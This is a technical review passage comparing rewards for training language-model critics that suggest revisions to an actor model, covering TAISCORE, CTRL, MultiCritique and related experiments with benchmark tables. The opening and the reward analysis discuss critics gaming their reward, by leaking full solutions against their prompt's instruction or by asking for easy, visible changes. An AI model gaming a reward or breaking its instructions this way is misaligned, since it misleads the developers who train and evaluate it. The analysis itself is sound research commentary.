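A critic that is better at the task than the actor can earn the reward more easily by solving the problem itself and putting the answer in the critique for the actor to copy. A user who only wants the right answer may not mind, but the training then produces a second problem-solver instead of a reviewer, and this critic will be of little use on problems it can't solve.

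CTRL's prompt tells the critic not to provide direct solutions, but the reward doesn't enforce this, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often the critic broke the instruction. One of their published examples shows how hard it would be to enforce. The program has to decide whether a circle of numbers could match a record of which neighbours are equal. The critique contains no code, but it describes a complete and correct algorithm. It covers how to group the positions that must hold equal numbers, how to process each symbol in the record, and which conflicts to check for at the end.

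The results with a stronger actor suggest that CTRL's critic did more than pass on its own solutions. It started as a model that solved 7.9% of CodeContests problems, yet one round of its critiques raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.6% to 23.0%. Passing on solutions could explain this gain only if the critic could solve some problems that GPT-4o couldn't.

Models that only follow instructions rarely give answers away. Klissarov and colleagues told a teacher model that had the solution not to reveal it, and the model revealed it in less than 1% of cases. On two of Cupiał and colleagues' tasks, a judge model found leaks in at most 5% of the feedback, even when the teacher knew the answer. But neither team trained its teachers to make the student succeed. Training with an outcome reward gives a critic a stronger incentive to leak, and the papers on CTRL and Critique-RL give no leak rate.

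Tang and colleagues screened their example critiques for leaked solutions before reinforcement learning, but their reward doesn't penalise leaks that appear during it. Over training, the average length of one critic's output grew from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 3,500. Tang and colleagues attribute this to more detailed critiques, but a longer output also gives the critic room to solve the problem itself. Masking the final answer, as Jiang and colleagues did in their feedback experiments, would stop a critic from passing on a numerical answer, but not an algorithm like the one in CTRL's example.

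## Scoring the critique and the revision together

Short stories and research reports have no answer key, so a developer who wants to reward a critic for improving them needs a judge. Comparing only the answers doesn't show whether the critique caused the improvement, so Kim and colleagues show the judge the instruction, the initial answer, the critique and the revised answer together. They call the resulting reward TAISCORE, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. To test it, they trained three critics with the same algorithm, one on this joint score, one on the quality of the critique alone and one on the improvement in the answer alone.

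### Larger critics and larger actors

Before training anything, the team ran a controlled test on 1,000 prompts from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. In some comparisons, one actor revised the same initial answer twice, once using a smaller critic's critique and once using a larger critic's. In others, a smaller and a larger actor each revised the same answer using the same critique.

A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, rated each critique without seeing the revision, then saw the revision and rated uptake. WritingBench's evaluator scored the answers, and the gain is the revised answer's score minus the initial answer's score. The table shows how much each measure changed when the larger model replaced the smaller one, on a 10-point scale.

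| Model replaced | Held fixed | Critique quality | Uptake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Actor, Qwen3-4B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Actor, Qwen3-8B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Actor, Qwen3-32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Actor, Llama 3.2 3B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Actor, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
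| Actor, Qwen3 4B to 32B | Critique | – | +1.296 | +0.375 |
| Actor, Qwen3 8B to 32B | Critique | – | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Actor, Llama 3B to 70B | Critique | – | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Actor, Llama 8B to 70B | Critique | – | +1.094 | +0.322 |

The larger critics' critiques always got better ratings than the smaller critics', but actors followed them no more closely on average, and the answers improved by only 0.09 points more. Larger actors followed the same critiques much more closely than smaller actors did, and their answers improved by 0.39 points more. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the actor that carries it out.

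Some of the larger actors' advantage probably doesn't come from the critiques. A 32B model would improve a 4B model's draft without any advice, and this test has no condition that measures by how much. The larger critics also did better than the summary suggests. Their gains were positive in all five comparisons, and largest in the two where critique quality rose most. On WritingBench's usual 100-point scale, the average gain of 0.09 becomes 0.9, which is larger than the later difference in the trained actor's score between any two of the three rewards.

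An example from the appendix shows how a better-rated critique can lead to lower uptake. The task is to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shapes its characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic's suggestions were a former rival, a bigger role for the mentor and an ending that shows how the journey changed other people. The 8B actor's revision largely included these, and in its new ending the villagers adopt the hero's calligraphy as a symbol of peace. The 32B critic's suggestion was a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The resulting revision added a few symbols and one subtler exchange, but never connected the rival to the climax. The 32B critique was rated higher for quality than the 8B critique (9.00 against 8.33), but its uptake was lower (3.50 against 8.75).

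In another case, the user wanted a love poem of 12 to 16 lines. The 32B critic recommended 12 to 14 lines with a seasonal progression, and the actor wrote 17 lines without one. When Yu and colleagues trained on critique preferences, the resulting critiques had a similar weakness, in that they were fuller but vaguer.

The team chose these cases because quality rose while uptake fell, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't show how common it is. The published comparison also leaves out the gains, and low uptake doesn't imply a worse answer. An actor that follows half of an ambitious critique may change its answer more than one that follows all of a modest critique. With the 4B and 8B Qwen actors, average uptake fell when the critic got larger, but the answers improved slightly more.

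### What each reward pays for

For the training experiments, Qwen3-8B served as both actor and critic, in separate copies, and gpt-oss-120B supplied all three rewards.

The critique-quality reward is the average of six scores from 1 to 10, which the judge gives without seeing a revision. The scores rate how specific, actionable, well prioritised, faithful, complete and constructive the critique is. For the outcome reward, the judge compares the initial and revised answers without seeing the critique. The reward is 1 if the judge prefers the revised answer, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if the revision is worse.

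For the joint score, the judge reads everything and rates four things from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique is faithful to the answer, specific, important and actionable
- whether the actor followed it
- whether the answer improved on the issue the critique raised
- whether the critique and revision kept to the user's request.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this number is used as the reward. The four ratings make the judge consider each question first, but no formula combines them into the overall score. The judge's instructions call for a low score if the answer improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

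During training, the critic writes four critiques of each initial answer, and the actor revises the answer once after each. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each critique with the others in its group, as CTRL's training did, and gives it an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean of the four rewards) / standard deviation of the four rewards

The next table applies this to four invented critiques of a short story. Advantages are in brackets, and a positive advantage makes the critique more probable.

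| Critique | What the actor does | Quality reward | Outcome reward | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan for a full redesign | Adopts fragments, slight improvement | 9 (+0.92) | 1 (+0.58) | 4 (−0.30) |
| One precise correction | Makes it, clear improvement | 7.5 (+0.27) | 1 (+0.58) | 9 (+1.71) |
| "Make it more engaging" | Fixes a plot hole by chance | 3 (−1.68) | 1 (+0.58) | 3 (−0.70) |
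| Sound request for a subplot | Garbles the story | 8 (+0.49) | 0 (−1.73) | 3 (−0.70) |

The quality reward is highest for the redesign, which this actor can't manage. The outcome reward doesn't distinguish the precise correction from the vague request, because both led to a better story. Only the joint score ranks the precise correction first.

The joint score therefore removes credit for lucky improvements. It also gives little credit to sound critiques that the actor fails to use, the problem Jiang and colleagues measured in *Feedback Friction*, because uptake and improvement both count. Kim and colleagues intend this, since they want a critic whose requests suit its actor. But a critic could also raise its score by asking for easy, visible changes, and only the judge's view of what is important prevents this. The instructions also reserve high scores for critiques that find a fault and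 lead to an improvement, so a critic gets little credit for correctly reporting that an answer needs no changes.

### Turning revisions into a better actor

The main test scores first answers, rather than critiques or revisions, from an actor that has trained on critique-guided revisions and no longer gets any help.

To build the training data, the actor answers each of 9,000 prompts, the trained critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. The judge then compares the two answers in random order without seeing the critique. The two answers become a candidate pair for the actor's DPO training only if the judge prefers the revision. Kim and colleagues divide the prompts into three pools of 3,000 and draw 2,000 pairs at random from each, so every actor trains on 6,000 pairs.

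Even the critique-quality reward therefore depends on revision preferences by the time it affects the actor. The selection also filters out many of a critic's failures. If a critic's advice ruins one answer in five, only its successes enter the training data, so the trained actors should differ less than the critics do.

The team trained on writing prompts and on research questions. The table also includes an actor trained on revisions made after critiques from gpt-oss-120B, which had no critic training. HelloBench tests long answers. The last column shows the percentage of reference key points that the actor's research reports covered.

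| Source of the critiques | WritingBench | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, text generation | Research, key points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actor before training) | 72.33 | 34.86 | 39.14 | 71.93 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 36.01 | 50.93 | 73.46 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 75.18 | 35.51 | 49.75 | 74.19 |
| Critic trained on revision gain | 75.63 | 35.35 | 45.14 | 74.37 |
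| Critic trained on the joint score | 75.96 | 36.48 | 53.78 | 75.21 |

The joint score came first in every column and on two further measures of the research reports. On WritingBench the choice of reward made little difference. The joint score raised the actor's result by 3.63 points, the outcome reward by 3.30 and the quality reward by 2.85. Evidently, training on revisions that a judge prefers helps regardless of how the critic was trained.

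The order of the two single rewards reverses on HelloBench's text-generation tasks, where critique quality beat revision gain by 4.6 points, though both did worse than the untrained critic. Scores on these tasks vary a lot: each actor produced three sets of answers, and for critique quality their scores had a standard deviation of 4.32. With so few sets, critique quality's lead over revision gain and its gap behind the joint score could both be due to chance. The joint score's 8.6-point lead over revision gain is much too large to be due to chance. On the open questions, all the differences between critics are within the noise.

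WritingBench scores varied little between the three sets of answers, with standard deviations of about 0.1, so the joint score's 0.33 lead over the outcome reward isn't due to chance variation in the actor's answers. But all three sets came from the same trained actor, and a second training run might have produced a better or worse one. For instance, Xi and colleagues' two equivalent rewards led to results up to 2.8 points apart.

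The joint score's lead on six measures is also weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the measures describe only two trained actors per reward, apparently one for writing and one for research. If the rewards were equally good and all the measures within a domain rose and fell together, the joint score would lead in both domains by chance one time in nine.

### Using another answer's critique

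Kim and colleagues also tested the critics more directly by having the untrained actor revise its WritingBench answers once and scoring every revision, including the bad ones. Answers gained 1.49 points with critiques from the untrained gpt-oss-120B, 1.90 with the quality-trained critic, 2.11 with the outcome-trained critic and 2.78 with the critic trained on the joint score.

Here the joint score leads the outcome reward by 0.67 points, twice its lead in the trained actors. That fits the idea that discarding failed revisions hides some of the difference between critics, although one comparison can't establish it.

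The team then varied what the actor received:

| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to improve the answer | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | +1.01 |
| A joint-score critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| The joint-score critique of this answer | +2.78 |

About a third of the joint-score critic's 2.78-point gain would have come from a second attempt without any critique, compared with about two thirds of the untrained critic's gain. Critiques in the same style but about other answers did worse than no critique, presumably because the actor tried to follow some of the irrelevant advice. The rest of the joint-score critic's gain therefore depended on the critique's content.

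Nobody shuffled the other critics' critiques between answers, which would have tested the main argument for the joint score. If an outcome reward also rewards general encouragement followed by a lucky revision, the outcome-trained critic's critiques should lose less of their benefit than the jointly scored critic's when the actor gets one meant for another answer. If they lost just as much, they would be equally specific, and the joint score's advantage would need a different explanation.

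### Is it the judge's information or its instructions?

The three rewards differ both in what the judge sees and in how it responds. The judge must give the outcome reward as a single number with no reasoning, but for the joint score it writes a reason for each of four ratings before choosing one of ten possible scores. Reasoning first may make a model's verdict more accurate, whatever it is judging.

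The coarse scale also wastes training data. Each critic supplied 2,000 preferred revisions from every pool of 3,000, so the judge must have preferred the revision for at least two thirds of the answers. If each revision independently had that chance of winning, all four in a group would win about 20% of the time, and the critic would learn nothing from that answer because the rewards would be identical. The true share is probably higher, since some answers are easier to improve than others. A fairer comparison would have used a judge that compared the two answers on several criteria, explained its ratings and gave a score from 1 to 10, still without seeing the critique.

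Because gpt-oss-120B gave every reward, a critic could also have learned that model's particular preferences. Kim and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 apply the joint score to 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. On pairs that neither judge scored as a tie, the two models preferred the same revision 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also shared a top choice on 89.5% of prompts, but this figure counts any overlap between tied top choices as agreement. If each judge had put two of the four revisions in joint first place at random, their choices would have overlapped 83% of the time. Other evaluators scored the trained actors, which is better evidence that the critics didn't learn only one judge's preferences. But those evaluators were apparently all models too, and models can share a preference for elaborate answers.

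In the only test with human judges, three university students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system wrote them, and the majority decided each case. They preferred the actor trained with the joint score to the untrained actor by 42 to 3, with 5 ties. They also preferred it to the actor trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques by 35 to 7, with 7 ties, even though those two actors were only 0.55 points apart on WritingBench. Readers might also have noticed a difference between the joint-score actor and the actors trained with the single rewards, which trailed it by 0.33 and 0.78 points, but the students were not shown those actors' answers.

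### Fitting the critic to its actor

If a critique's usefulness depends on the actor, a critic should do best with the actor it trained with. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the Qwen3-8B critic on the joint score, each with a different actor applying its critiques. They then used all three to produce training pairs for the same actor, Qwen3-8B.

| Actor used to train the critic | WritingBench score of the Qwen3-8B actor |
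|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.96 |

The critics trained with another actor still helped, but both did slightly worse than the critic trained on critique quality, which scored 75.18. That critic was trained on Qwen3-8B's initial answers, but its reward ignored the revisions. A joint score measured on the wrong actor may therefore be no better than a rating of the critique's text, which takes less compute. The two substitute actors were also smaller than Qwen3-8B, so this test can't show whether their critics did worse because the actors were mismatched or because they were weaker. Training a critic with a larger actor and then using it with Qwen3-8B would help distinguish these explanations.

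The critic that best suits an actor changes as the actor learns. In the team's co-evolving version, critic and actor take turns training for three rounds. In each round, the critic trains on 2,000 prompts with the current actor, and the actor then trains on 2,000 new pairs. The total amount of training is unchanged. The actor's WritingBench score rose from 75.96 to 76.72, and its results on every other measure improved too. The students preferred its answers to the single-stage actor's by 36 to 5, with 8 ties.

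Retraining the critic may not account for all of the improvement. In the three-round version, the actor also learned from revisions of its own recent answers, while in the single-stage version all 6,000 pairs came from the untrained actor. The newer pairs might have helped even with a frozen critic, but the experiment did not include a three-round version with one.

Li and colleagues, whose ECHO method also trains an actor and critic together, did freeze the critic. Besides the losses on shopping and laboratory tasks described earlier, the actor's score fell from 91.25 to 85.75 on simulated household tasks and from 47.25 to 40.25 on questions that required searching for evidence. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe why each failed attempt went wrong, and found that the typical causes shifted during training. These results support updating the critic, although the frozen one was apparently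 untrained.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired earlier and later versions of a critic and an actor that had learned together to build web pages. Every version of the actor did better with later critics. If critics mainly needed to match their actors, early actors would have done best with early critics. The latest actor and critic together scored highest, with 41.5 on a test of working pages, compared with 38.4 for the earliest pair. Continued training seems to make a critic better in general, and a close match may add to that.

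### Combined rewards with tests instead of a judge

Meng and colleagues also compared rewards without a judge model, using a browser to test web pages by clicking through them. They trained one 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write pages, critique them from their source code and revise them. One reward for the critic was based on its verdicts about which of the user's requirements the page met, and another on the average gain over three revisions. The table shows scores after revision on two benchmarks.

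| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Revision gain only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| No critic, trained to revise unaided | 40.0 | 26.7 |

As with the text-generation tasks, the better single reward differs between the two benchmarks. Using both rewards from the start never beat the better one alone. The combination that succeeded rewarded verdicts first, as Critique-RL does.

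One model plays every role here, so the critic's reward also affects the first drafts. On WebGen-Bench, revision added 11.9 points to the first draft when the critic's reward was revision gain alone, but only 4.7 points under the best combination. The combination still had the higher final score because its first drafts were far better, at 34.2 against 22.7. Weak drafts leave more room for improvement and also lower the final score, so neither the gain nor the final score proves which reward produced better critiques.

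*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined similar rewards for a critic that helps a model detect sarcasm in posts with pictures. With the full reward, F1 scores on two test sets were 83.1 and 80.7. They fell to 82.2 and 79.6 without the reward for scoring the initial answer correctly, and to 82.6 and 79.4 without the reward for successful revisions. These drops are small, and removing a reward for using the right output format lowered the scores nearly as much.

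The critic mattered more. On the first test set, the actor scored 81.1 without revising and 75.9 when it revised without a critic. It scored 81.5 when it revised with a critic trained only on examples, and 83.1 after that critic had also trained on the results of the actor's revisions.

### Keeping only the pairs on which both judgments agree

Another way to use both judgments is to check one against the other before training. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MultiCritique, which starts from critique preferences and discards those that the revisions don't support.

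Four models critique each answer, listing one fault at a time with its location, severity and a suggested fix. GPT-4 reads all four critiques and classifies each comment by quality, and every flawed comment adds penalty points to its critique. When the totals of two critiques differ enough (the threshold is five points), the one with fewer points becomes the preferred critique of a pair.

To check GPT-4's choice, four other models, each with about 7 billion parameters, revise the answer eight times after each critique, for a total of 32 revisions per critique. A reward model scores the revisions, except in mathematics, where the score depends on whether the final answer matches the solution. Lan and colleagues keep the pair if the revisions based on GPT-4's preferred critique have the higher average score. They use the roughly 19,700 remaining pairs to train a reward model for critiques and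 then, by reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter critic.

They describe the surviving critiques as consistently leading to better revisions, but the rule doesn't require consistency. It uses only the average across the four actors, so a large gain for one can outweigh small losses for the other three. It also sets no minimum lead, so a pair of equally useful critiques would survive half the time.

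Such a filter can reduce the share of wrong labels. Suppose GPT-4 picks the better critique 70% of the time, the comparison of revisions picks it 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 60% of pairs, and on those pairs they are right 87.5% of the time. The filter therefore discards 40% of the data but lowers the error rate to 12.5%, compared with 30% for GPT-4 alone and 25% for the comparison of revisions alone. If both tend to make the same mistake, such as rewarding length, the filter removes far fewer of the resulting wrong labels.

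In the ablation, the critic also trained on pairs that hadn't gone through the filter. GPT-4 rated the critiques and the revised answers from 1 to 10. The last column is the percentage of revised mathematics and programming answers that were correct.

| Critic | Critique rating | Revision rating | Correct revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.71 | 5.78 | 19.33 |
| After, without the filter | 4.84 | 5.99 | 18.79 |
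| After, with the filter | 6.07 | 6.33 | 19.26 |

Without the filter, training on critique preferences lowered GPT-4's ratings of the critiques but slightly raised its ratings of the revised answers. With the filter, both ratings rose. Although the filter checks the revisions, adding it raised the final critique rating by 1.23 points and the final revision rating by only 0.34.

Lan and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noisy pairs. The penalty system may also have contributed. Penalties add up, so a critique with more comments can collect more of them, and unfiltered training could favour short critiques that overlook faults. GPT-4 compared the final critiques with references, which would expose the omissions. Requiring better revisions would remove some pairs in which the shorter critique won only because it left faults out. Nobody tested this explanation, and the ablation has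 no version that drops the same number of pairs at random.

Even with the filter, reinforcement learning barely changed the share of correct revisions (last column), so the improvement appears only where a model rated the answers. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that revision quality is a proxy for critique quality and that their reward model's accuracy may vary between tasks.

A developer can also filter pairs without any revisions. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), which trains small critics for programming agents, has a judge model pick the best and worst of ten critiques. It keeps the pair only if the judge finds the preferred critique correct and clear and the rejected one incorrect or unclear. This takes much less compute than 64 revisions per pair, but it would keep a correct, clear critique even if the actor couldn't do what it recommended.

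MultiCritique would discard that pair if the revisions came out worse, so the critic would learn nothing from it. A joint score would keep the example and lower the probability of the overambitious critique. The filter also records only which critique won in each surviving pair, whereas the joint score can distinguish a narrow success from a clear one. However, MultiCritique is less likely to reward a critique for a lucky revision. It prefers a critique only if GPT-4 also rated it higher, and it averages the results of 32 revisions, while each joint score depends on one.

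In the seasons example, the judge usually preferred the thorough critique A, but the weak actor wrote better revisions after the one-sentence critique B. A filter tested on that actor would usually drop the pair. A joint score would probably favour B, because the actor copied in the right cause and the explanation improved. A critic that serves only the weak actor needs to learn from this pair. If the critic also serves stronger actors, which did better with A, leaving the pair out may be safer.
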